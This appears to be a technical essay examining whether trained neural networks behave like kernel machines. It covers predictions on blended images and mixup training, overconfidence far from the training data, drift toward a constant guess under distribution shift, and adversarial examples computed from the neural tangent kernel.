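The post recommends Greg Yang's work on an infinite-width limit in which, unlike in the lazy limit, hidden units keep changing. A fixed kernel may still be a reasonable model of the second stage of transfer, when an engineer adapts a trained network with small parameter changes. The kernel can stay nearly constant during this stage, but it is the trained network's kernel, which already contains what the network learned from the first task.

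### What "similar" means after training

Similarity under the final NTK describes how the network would respond to further training, and two inputs can be similar in this sense without looking alike. It doesn't measure how much one input contributed to the prediction for the other. In the four-point example, the final similarity between (1, 1.2) and (1, −1.2) is 0.38, about a tenth of the similarity of (1, 1.2) to itself. Yet over all of training, (1, −1.2) contributed less than a fiftieth as much as (1, 1.2) did to the output at (1, 1.2). Only the sum along the training path gives the contributions.

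The final kernel also depends on the network's own answers. In the same example, w · x equals f(x)/a, so the kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + f(x)f(x′)/a²

The second term is the product of the two outputs, so it makes two inputs more similar when the network gives them the same answer. The formulas for larger networks are more complicated, but their gradients also include the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits. If such a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the most similar training images will therefore tend to be cats, and their agreement with the prediction is not independent evidence that it is right.

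## Inputs that mix two classes

In a Gaussian kernel vote between two training examples of different classes, the log-odds change at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line from one example to the other. This rate is proportional to the squared distance between the examples. Trained networks mostly switch from one class to the other once along the line, as expected, but almost any classifier would do this too. No published experiment seems to have measured the rate.

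A "mixture of a cat and a dog" could mean three different kinds of picture. The first is a pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, which looks like a double exposure. The second is an ordinary photograph that contains both animals, and the third is a photograph of a single animal that is hard to identify. A classifier might give 50% "cat" and 50% "dog" in all three cases, though for different reasons.

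### The prediction for a blend

Let a be a training example of class A and b one of class B, a distance D apart. The blend x = m a + (1 − m) b moves in a straight line from b to a as m goes from 0 to 1. It is at distance (1 − m)D from a and mD from b. If no other example matters, a Gaussian smoother with bandwidth s gives

log-odds of A = [m² − (1 − m)²] D² / 2s² = (2m − 1) D² / 2s²

The probability of A therefore follows an S-shaped curve through 50% at the midpoint. The larger the ratio D/s, the more abrupt the switch. The probability rises from 10% to 90% between m = 0.36 and m = 0.64 when D is four bandwidths, and between m = 0.48 and m = 0.52 when D is ten.

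Kernel machines behave differently because they don't divide by the total similarity. The table gives the outputs for A and B when a and b are the only training examples:

| Rule | m = 0.5 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoother, D/s = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Gaussian smoother, D/s = 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Gaussian smoother, D/s = 10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
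| Gaussian kernel machine, D/s = 4 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.06 | 0.61, 0.01 |
| Linear kernel machine | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Kernel machine with a ReLU NTK | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.49, 0.27 | 0.67, 0.15 |

The Gaussian machine gives both classes low scores at the midpoint because neither example is close. With the linear kernel x · x′, the output is linear in x, so the score for a blend is the same blend of the scores for a and b. The last row uses the infinite-width NTK of the two-layer network from the earlier example, with perpendicular unit vectors a and b. Its scores also drop in the middle, but the difference between the two class scores is almost linear in m. A very wide ReLU network trained on these two examples would therefore switch gradually between the classes.

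If a third class has an example c at distance D from both a and b, then c is 0.87D from their midpoint, whereas a and b are 0.5D from it. The weight of c in the smoother is exp(−D²/4s²) times that of a. When D/s is 4, this factor is 0.018, so c gets less than 1% of the vote, though a hundred such examples would together get nearly half. When D/s is 10, it would take about 70 billion of them to match the weight of a alone.

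A collage is a crude model of a photograph that contains both animals. Suppose it takes a fraction q of its pixels from a and the rest from b, and the differences between a and b are spread evenly over the image. Its squared distances from a and b are (1 − q)D² and qD², so the log-odds are (2q − 1)D²/2s², the same as for a blend. The smoother therefore gives the same output for a half-and-half collage as for a pixel average, although the two images look nothing alike. The Gaussian machine gives different outputs because the collage is farther from both examples. At D/s = 4, it gives each class 0.02 for the collage and 0.14 for the average.

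In a real photograph of two animals, the background and the animals' sizes and positions all affect the pixel distances, so the collage formula is of little use. The formula for blends may still apply to the network's internal features. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, found that networks trained to recognise objects show "multiple object normalization", an effect also seen in the brain. The response to several objects together is close to the average of the responses to each one alone.

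### Two kernel rules can disagree at the midpoint

In the three-point example, the input 2 is halfway between the class A point at 1 and the class B point at 3. The smoother with bandwidth 1 gives class B only 0.45, because the other class A point, at 0, adds to A's share. Kernel regression with the same kernel scores B higher, at 0.51 against 0.42 for A, because it again gives the label of the point at 0 a negative weight (−0.31). The class a network assigns to a midpoint therefore isn't enough to tell whether the network computes a kernel sum.

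### Lines between real images

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) followed a network's output along straight lines between images of ships and planes. The network had 12 layers, took 200 wavelet coefficients per image as input instead of pixels, and classified 84% of test images correctly. For most pairs, both images were far from the decision boundary and the line between them crossed it once. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images.

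The two-example formula predicts a single crossing, but a linear classifier also crosses its boundary at most once on any line. The formula is too simple to explain two other results. Of the lines between two correctly classified test ships, 11% left the "ship" region, which can't happen if only the two endpoints vote. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also drew lines between pairs of points on the decision boundary. With only two examples, a smoother's boundary is flat, so its output would stay at 50% along such a line. The network's output did not stay at 50%, so its boundary is curved, as a smoother's can be with more examples.

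In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) randomly blended pairs of images that an ImageNet-trained network assigned to the same class. The blend stayed in that class about 80% of the time. Blends of five or more such images usually fell outside it. In one example, the straight line between two images of the same class passed through four other classes.

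A Gaussian smoother also predicts that blends of more images are less stable. Suppose all training examples are a distance D apart. In the average of k of them, each of the k examples has exp(D²/2ks²) times the weight of any other example. When D/s is 10, this factor is about 70 billion for two images but only 22,000 for five. The five together have as much weight as 110,000 other examples, far fewer than the 1.3 million training images in ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because Fawzi and colleagues blended validation images that the network had not trained on. A simpler explanation for the instability is that averaging five photographs produces a grey blur.

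They also looked for the 200 directions in which the boundary curves most, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found the networks much more sensitive to noise along those directions than to other noise. A step from one image towards another had only about 10% of its length along those directions, compared with 25% for a random step, so it should disturb the output less than random noise of the same size. This suggests that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity for these networks, whereas a Gaussian kernel on pixels gives equal similarity to all inputs at the same distance.

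*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) plotted class regions on planes through three randomly chosen images, where each point inside the triangle they form is a blend of the three. Very wide networks produced nearly the same regions each time they were retrained. This fits the theory that very wide networks share one kernel, but very narrow networks were also highly reproducible.

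### Networks usually pick one image

At m = 0.5, a blend is equally far from both images in pixel distance, so the two-example formula predicts a tie. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) tested this case by averaging every pair of 180 ImageNet photographs. They counted an image as recognised if the network's top five classes for the average and for that image alone shared at least one class. They also showed 90 of the averages to people for a tenth of a second each.

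| Recognised | VGG19 network, top five | VGG19 network, top two | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 76.5% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Both | 17.4% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Neither | 6.0% | 21.4% | 23.2% |

The network usually recognised only one of the two images, whichever cutoff Gruber and colleagues used. How often it recognised both or neither depended heavily on the cutoff. When the network and people each recognised a single image, it was the same image in 79% of cases.

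The network tended to assign a mixed input to the class of whichever image had more edges. Gruber and colleagues measured edges by summing the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and this sum alone predicted the network's output 77% of the time. Average brightness had almost no predictive value.

A linear kernel applied to edge maps would produce the same preference. The edge map of a 50/50 average is the average of the two edge maps, so its inner product with the first map exceeds its inner product with the second by half the difference between the two maps' squared lengths. These squared lengths are the edge measure. A Gaussian kernel on the same maps would give a tie. The result is therefore evidence against a vote based on distance in pixels or edge maps, but a learned similarity could place the average much closer to one of the images.

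### Training on blends

Some engineers train networks on blended inputs to improve accuracy. The standard method, *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), draws two training examples and a random proportion m, then blends both the inputs and the one-hot labels in that proportion. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog gets the label 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". Mixup lowered the test error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

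Mixup trains a network to give the cat a probability equal to m, which is 60% at m = 0.6, whereas the Gaussian smoother with D/s = 4 would give 83%. But the blends are training examples in mixup, so a network that outputs 60% for such a blend has learned its training labels. That output is weak evidence of how a network trained without mixup would classify inputs between two training examples.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on blends, counting a miss whenever the predicted class was neither of the two in the blend. The ordinary network had more misses than the mixup network, and its output was more sensitive to small changes in the blends. Misses cannot occur under the two-example formula, so other examples or a different similarity measure must account for them.

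In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) plotted the last-layer features of blends for three classes at a time. In ordinary networks, most blends lay loosely along the direction of one class or another, and those with m near 0.5 filled a noisy area in between. In mixup networks, blends of two classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, and confidence fell as m approached 0.5. In networks trained with mixup and the squared loss, the features of a blend were simple weighted averages of the class features, as in the linear case. The plots suggest that ordinary networks strongly favor one class over more of the line than mixup networks do, but they don't show how probability changes with m.

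Mensink and Mettes (2023), in *Infinite Class Mixup*, measured such curves using 99,000 blends of CIFAR-100 test images. They used the squared length of the feature vector as a measure of confidence. In networks trained with standard mixup, it was about the same for blends as for unmixed images. In networks trained with their variant, which blends the last-layer weights of the two classes instead of the labels, it was higher for unmixed images, and the difference between the two class scores depended more strongly on m. They did not include an ordinary network in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the pattern comes from training on blends.

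People's judgements also depart from mixup's straight line. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and colleagues told 81 participants which two classes each blend contained and asked them to estimate the proportions. The median estimates followed an S-shaped curve through the midpoint, but estimates for individual blends could be far from that curve. Participants judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird.

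### Blends that look like a third class

An equal blend of a handwritten 1 and 5 can look like an 8. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of valid inputs, each with a single correct label. If a blend is a valid 8, mixup still labels it half "1" and half "5", and no classifier can match both that label and the correct one. A kernel vote would account for an ordinary network's prediction of "8", because the blend is close to real training examples of 8s. The earlier calculation gave the third class little weight only because it assumed that class's examples were far from the blend.

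The same conflict occurs in the three-point example. A blend of two thirds of the point at 0 (class A) and one third of the point at 3 (class B) lands on the training point at 1. Mixup labels the blend one third B, but the training point's own label is A. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, derive the best function under mixup for inputs on a line. They average the labels of all the pairs whose blends can produce the input. At 2, the pair at 0 and 3 gives B a label of 0.67 and the pair at 1 and 3 gives 0.50, for an average of 0.58. This slightly overstates the effect of the longer pair, whose blends are spread more thinly along the line, and correcting for that gives 0.57. To reduce such conflicts, they give distant pairs less weight in training.

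*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a data set where mixup stops a network from fitting its original labels, but also proves that under mild conditions the best classifier for the blends fits the original data too. *GenLabel* (2022) uses 38 data sets to compare ordinary mixup with a version that leaves out the intruding blends, and finds that intrusion still lowers accuracy on several of the data sets.

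Intrusion may be rarer in photographs. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measures the squared distance from each blend's features to the nearest example of any class not in the blend. On CIFAR-100, this distance averaged between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixing methods. The proposed explanation is that real images fill only a tiny part of the feature space, so most blends land in the empty space between classes. However, a minority of blends could still land very close to another class without lowering the average much.

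In text, intrusion seems to be common. *inversedMixup* (2026) describes a method for turning blended sentence features back into readable sentences, so that people can check the labels. Some sentences clearly belonged to just one of the two original classes, and others belonged to a different class. Both problems occurred at all mixing ratios. Replacing the blended labels with single labels from a language model improved the trained classifiers.

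### What would test the kernel prediction

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an essay on research methods, proposes testing whether mixup works as intended by checking whether the logits change roughly linearly with m. Between two isolated examples, a Gaussian smoother and a linear classifier both give log-odds that are exactly linear in m, so passing this test would not distinguish between them.

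The slope would be more informative. In the smoother, it is D²/s², so doubling the distance between a and b quadruples the slope, whereas doubling it in the same direction in a linear classifier only doubles the slope. Researchers could measure the slope for many pairs of training images and compare it with their squared distance, either in pixels or under the network's empirical NTK. They would need pairs with few other training examples near the line, since the formula doesn't include those.

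None of the 2025 and 2026 work covered here makes this comparison. Diaz-Rodriguez reports no new measurements. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* tracks the kernel during training but doesn't test the network on blends. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) shows that, on toy data, intrusion under standard mixup distorts the boundary between two of the classes, but its aim is to compare training methods.

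### Both classes or neither

A 50/50 output from a Gaussian smoother means only that the total similarities to the two classes are equal. They can be equal at any level:

| Input | Distance to the nearest example of each class | Similarity to each | Smoother's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous object | 0.5 bandwidths | 0.88 | 50/50 |
| Pixel average, D/s = 4 | 2 bandwidths | 0.14 | 50/50 |
| Half-and-half collage, D/s = 4 | 2.8 bandwidths | 0.02 | 50/50 |
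| Unrelated image | 10 bandwidths | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50/50 |

Dividing by the total similarity removes the information that separates these cases. Softmax has the same effect on logits, because only their differences matter.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. If a photograph contains both animals, the network may have strong evidence for each, but softmax forces it to output something like 50/50. If the photograph shows a cactus, the network must still divide 100% between the two classes, perhaps as 15% cat and 85% dog. With a separate yes-or-no output for each class, the network could output 90% for both classes in the first case and low values for both in the second.

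The raw logits of a two-class softmax network don't reliably show whether both classes are present. For each training image, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two logits are equal and opposite, so training rewards the difference between the logits but never a high or low sum. With more classes, the other logits provide some context. A thousand-class network that gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each has ruled out the other 998 classes, but this doesn't show that both animals are present.

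A related problem is that the top class in a two-class network always gets at least 50% confidence, even if the image fits neither class. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes rescaling confidence so that an even split counts as zero for any number of classes. This makes networks with different numbers of classes easier to compare, but a clear photograph of a cat and a dog could also get zero confidence.

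Collins and colleagues asked people to estimate the proportions in each blend and to rate their confidence in that estimate. Average confidence was 0.79 for blends with a 90/10 split and 0.63 for equal blends. The researchers then trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends, and measured how well the outputs matched people's labels for ordinary test images. The cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 1.65 with mixup's labels and 1.78 with people's estimated proportions. It fell to 1.48 when the researchers also made the labels less certain wherever people had reported low confidence.

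## Inputs far from the training data and small perturbations

On inputs that resemble none of the training data, a kernel rule can approach certainty, the overall class proportions or a score of zero, depending on the kernel and on whether the rule divides by the total similarity. Trained networks show several of these behaviours. A classifier that predicts by a kernel vote can also have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change that flips the predicted class.

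### Five kernel rules far from the data

In the three-point example, class A has points at 0 and 1, and class B has a point at 3. At x = 20, far to the right of all three, five kernel rules give these outputs:

| Rule | Output for A | Output for B | Behaviour farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoother, s = 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Approaches certainty |
| Laplace smoother, ℓ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Stays the same |
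| Smoother with weights 1/r | 0.64 | 0.36 | Approaches the class proportions |
| Gaussian kernel machine, s = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Approaches zero |
| Kernel machine with a ReLU NTK and biases | −4.0 | 6.5 | Grows with distance |

The Gaussian smoother becomes certain because its log-odds are linear in the input. For one example a of class A and one example b of class B,

log-odds of B = (‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖²) / 2s² = [x · (b − a) + constant] / s²

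because the ‖x‖² terms cancel. With the points at 1 and 3, the log-odds at x = 20 are 36, which leaves class A a share of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. When there are many examples, the outermost one in the direction of x ends up with nearly the whole vote. If its label is wrong, the smoother is certain of the wrong class over a region that extends to infinity.

For a Laplace smoother, the log-odds are (‖x − a‖ − ‖x − b‖)/ℓ. The difference between the two distances can't exceed the distance between a and b, so the log-odds level off. With weights of 1/r, only the ratio of the distances matters. This ratio approaches 1 as x moves far from the training data, so all the training examples end up with nearly equal weights.

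A Gaussian kernel machine doesn't divide by the total similarity, so its scores vanish together with the similarities. If the scores are logits, softmax turns them into an even split. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, calculated how far away this happens. Let α be the sum of the absolute differences between two classes' coefficients, for the pair of classes where it is largest. With C classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/C if the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

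2s² log(α / log(1 + Cε))

With ten classes and α = 100, all the probabilities lie between 9% and 11% for inputs more than 3.7 bandwidths from the training data. Even with α = 1,000,000, the same is true beyond 5.7 bandwidths.

A ReLU NTK behaves in the opposite way, although it resembles the Laplace kernel on the sphere. Without biases, the kernel doubles when the input's length doubles, and so do the logits. If two logits differ by 1, the leading class has a probability of 73%. Making the input ten times as long raises that probability to 99.995%. The random initial function f₀ grows at the same rate, so two networks with the same kernel but different random starts can assign probabilities near 100% to different classes.

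A machine without biases can't fit the three-point example, because its output at 3 must be three times its output at 1. Each input in the table therefore includes a constant 1, which acts as a bias. The scores still grow almost in proportion to distance, reaching −8.7 and 13.0 at x = 40.

### ReLU networks along a ray

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of any width, in the kernel regime or not, also produce near-certain predictions far from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region. From there on, the differences between the logits change at constant rates. Unless two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit, the leading class's probability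 approaches 100%.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical slopes in any region. It also covers convolutional and residual networks. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled up without limit and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and at least 98.7% of them still got more than 95% confidence. Valid images that resemble nothing in the training data can therefore get confident predictions, although the scaling factors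 here were chosen to produce high confidence.

The proof does not show how far out the linear behaviour begins. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime approach it quickly. At a distance t along any ray, the slope of the output differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks as 1/t. Adding a bias is equivalent to appending a 1 to the input, so x = tv becomes (tv, 1). The angle between this vector and (v, 0) shrinks as 1/t, so the share of units that x has in common with each training example soon stops changing.

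In experiments, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in networks' outputs just outside the training range. This held for various depths, widths and learning rates, including in networks outside the kernel regime.

Linear extrapolation is correct when the true function is linear and the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the kernel regime learns a linear function in d dimensions exactly from as few as 2d examples, if the examples are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. When one coordinate of the training data was constant or always positive, the networks extrapolated badly. They also failed on quadratic and cosine functions.

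These results are for regression. The consequences are worse for a classifier, because softmax turns a linearly growing logit difference into near-certainty, even where the true class probability is 50%.

### Drift toward a constant guess

In other experiments, networks become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs often move toward the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the list of class proportions in the training set. The smoother with weights of 1/r approaches the same output.

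They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruptions of increasing strength |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and artworks |
| Animals and objects (two data sets) | Same classes, different subclasses |
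| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| Photographs of faces | Blurred faces |

To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the shifted data from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's average output came to the constant guess. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three losses.

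The reviews are weak evidence because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks usually assign lower confidence to inputs they misclassify, even without a shift.

For classifiers with balanced classes, softmax also returns the constant guess when all the logits shrink to zero, so those results can't distinguish the two explanations. The regression results can, because those networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose as the shift increased, but it would have fallen if the outputs had only shrunk.

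Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. In a trained network, the features of training images lie mostly in a few directions, and the next layer's weights respond mainly to those. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the biases, which don't depend on the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the constant guess.

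This mechanism resembles that of a Gaussian kernel machine with an added constant, f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ). As the similarities K(x, xᵢ) approach zero, the output approaches b, which needn't match the class proportions. For deep ReLU networks with a single bias in the last layer, Kang and colleagues proved that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to misclassification. The bias approximates the constant guess only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the full data set.

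The drift is consistent with the theorem about rays because Hein and colleagues made inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed their content. One kernel can produce both effects. In the two-layer ReLU NTK with trained hidden weights and no biases, similarity grows in proportion to the input's length but is zero when two inputs are perpendicular. A long input in a familiar direction therefore gets large logits, whereas an input perpendicular to all the training data gets logits of zero, apart from f₀.

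The drift can also stop well short of the constant guess, which would have a confidence of 10% on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial images of digits produced stronger features than ordinary images and moved the outputs away from the constant guess. Scattered noise pixels in photographs of faces did the same in a network that predicted age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can produce a more extreme output than usual if it contains patterns that the network has learned to use.

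The drift can be useful if the constant guess is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, always choosing the same class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on predicting the average reward for each choice will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the shift increased. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, so its constant guess is still a class.

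### Learning the rule behind the examples

A network could also extrapolate correctly by learning the rule that produced its training labels. Courtois and colleagues tested this with a task in which the network was given the outline of a connected shape and had to fill in the interior. A simple rule that solves the task is to move along each row of pixels and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline.

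After training on 10,000 images, a convolutional network produced shapes that overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. On a much more intricate shape, the overlap was only 51%. Courtois and colleagues conclude that the network compared shapes with known examples and hadn't learned the rule. The failure shows that it hadn't learned the general rule, but the network could have learned a flawed rule instead of comparing shapes with examples.

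Results on their one-dimensional version of the task cast doubt on distance from the training data as the explanation. They trained a larger version of the architecture built for this task on strings containing ten ones. Its error was about 10⁻³ on new strings with ten ones, 10⁻² on strings with twenty and 10⁻⁴ on strings with four. Strings with four ones are also unlike the training data, yet the network did better on them, probably because they have fewer switches to track.

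Guo and colleagues use the network's gradients to explain failures to extrapolate. In the kernel regime, training moves the parameters only along combinations of the training examples' gradients. If a new input's gradient has a part outside those combinations, training can't use that part to correct the output. They also prove that when the kernel changes during training, the error left after convergence lies mostly in patterns that the kernel can't learn. In simple numerical examples, they report that gaps in the rank of the gradient space accompany failures to extrapolate. This explanation is more specific than distance between inputs, since two images can be far apart in pixels and still have gradients in the same space.

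### Does distance from the training data flag errors?

A kernel smoother gives each class a share of the vote based on how similar its training examples are to the input. A split vote can show that the input resembles several classes, but only a low total similarity can show that it resembles none. Softmax confidence is similar to these vote shares, so a measure of distance from the training data could help detect inputs that resemble no class.

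Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found no benefit from adding a distance measure. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, where it misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. For each image, he measured the distance between its last-layer features and the average features of the predicted class. He then checked how often each score ranked an error as more suspicious than a correct prediction:

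| Score | Errors ranked above correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 92.3% |
| Confidence and entropy combined | 92.4% |
| Distance to the class average | 82.2% |
| All three combined | 88.1% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse. This can happen because logistic regression, which combined the scores, optimises predicted error probabilities and not the ranking. Gogulapati also set thresholds that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 5% among accepted predictions. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-score combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 images, neither distance alone nor the combination could provide the guarantee.

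The result comes from one training run, and all the test images came from the same source as the training images. Most errors on such images probably occur when an image resembles two classes, which would show up as split shares rather than a low total. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that distance could flag unfamiliar images. Its distance measure was also crude, because it used one average per class, taken from fewer than 100 images, instead of distances to individual training examples.

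Confidence alone is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. With Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of house-number images.

Hein and colleagues tried to fix this by adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give them equal class probabilities. Average confidence fell from 82% to 10% on similar noise and from 80% to 33% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. A kernel sum could produce this pattern if noise is similar to house numbers but not to CIFAR-100 photographs, though nobody measured those similarities. Small changes chosen to raise the network's confidence on the noise images brought it back to 98.5%. Training on noise altered in this way lowered that figure to 11%.

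### A smooth vote can flip under a tiny change

Adversarial examples seem to be a strong objection to the kernel vote. A small change to an image barely affects its distance to any training image, so a smooth vote shouldn't flip. This reasoning holds close to a training example. If a and b are the only training examples and are a distance D apart, an input at a has to move D/2 towards b before its class changes.

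But a new photograph can be almost equally far from examples of two classes. Suppose its distance is 10 from the nearest cat image and 10.5 from the nearest dog image, those two images are 14 apart, and no other example affects the vote. The squared distances differ by 10.25. Moving the photograph by δ in the direction from the cat image to the dog image changes this difference by 2 × 14 × δ, so the vote flips at δ = 0.37, less than 4% of the distance to either image. If the difference between the cat and dog images is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.0066 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a standard image file.

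The flipped prediction can also be confident. The log-odds of a Gaussian smoother are linear along this path, so a step of 0.73 gives the dog label the same probability that the cat label had originally. With a narrow bandwidth, that probability could be nearly 100%.

Kernel regression can be even more sensitive. The slope of its output is the sum of aᵢ times the slope of K(x, xᵢ), so large coefficients of opposite sign can make the output steep even if the kernel is smooth.

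### Attacks computed from the NTK

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that NTK predictors do have adversarial examples. With labels y of +1 and −1, their attack replaces the input x by

x − yε × sign(∇f(x))

where ∇f(x) is the slope of the kernel prediction with respect to the pixels. Every pixel changes by ε in the direction that lowers the score of the correct class. The formula needs only the training data and the network's architecture, so an attacker can compute it before anyone has trained the network.

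Attacks computed from the kernel were tested on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate, including one that distinguished cars from planes in CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the pixel gradients of the kernel and of the network pointed in nearly the same direction. The kernel attacks lowered the network's accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the network itself, and by the end of training both reduced it to 0%.

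Adversarial examples often transfer between unrelated models, so the matching drop in accuracy is not strong evidence by itself that the network is a kernel machine. The agreement between the gradients is better evidence. But these networks were designed to be close to the kernel regime, and Tsilivis and Kempe say that other architectures and data sets need closer study.

They also split the kernel prediction into one part per eigenvector vᵢ of the Gram matrix, with eigenvalue λᵢ:

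f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = K(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢ · y) / λᵢ

Each part is itself a classifier. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust to attacks, and some were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to an image's dominant colour. Many parts with smaller eigenvalues classified ordinary images better than chance but failed under attack.

Gradient descent learns the parts with large eigenvalues first, so robustness declines as training continues. The kernel sum that a network computes very early in training, K(x, X)y, has the same parts as the final prediction, but each is multiplied by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so the sum relies more on the robust parts. However, keeping only the robust parts of the final prediction did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

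Engineers usually make networks robust by training them on adversarial examples. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical NTK of a deep convolutional network during such training. The kernel changed direction faster than in ordinary training, but it settled earlier and grew much less. More of its weight was on the 20 largest eigenvalues. As this network became robust, its kernel changed in ways that a fixed-kernel theory leaves out.

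### Noisy labels and worst-case error

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression with noisy labels when an adversary may move each test input by up to r. They measured the expected squared error at the worst input within reach. If the true function has q derivatives, with q at least 1, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

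n^(−2q/(2q+d)) + r²

where n is the number of training examples and d the dimension. The first term is the usual cost of learning from limited data. The second arises because the true function itself can change by an amount proportional to r within the adversary's reach. For q above d/2, a wide ReLU network in the kernel regime achieves this rate if training stops at the right time.

If training continues until the network fits every label, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to log(n × r^d), where n × r^d is roughly the number of training examples the adversary can reach. The adversary can move the input to the example with the largest label error, where the network reproduces that error exactly. Among 1,000 Gaussian errors, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, so the squared error is more than 11 times the noise variance.

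This argument assumes only an exact fit, so it also applies to votes that fit every label, such as the one-neighbour rule, and to the spiked kernel of Haas and colleagues. That kernel predicts well on average because its spikes are thin, but an adversary can move the input onto a spike. In classification the error is bounded, but the mechanism is the same. If 1% of the labels are wrong and 100 training examples are within reach, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has a wrong label.

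Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK predictions for artificial data in one and five dimensions and for a medical data set with ten variables. On all three data sets, the worst-case error fell and then rose as training continued. It rose drastically on the one-dimensional data and levelled off at a high value on the other two. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points, and it developed sharp peaks at those points.

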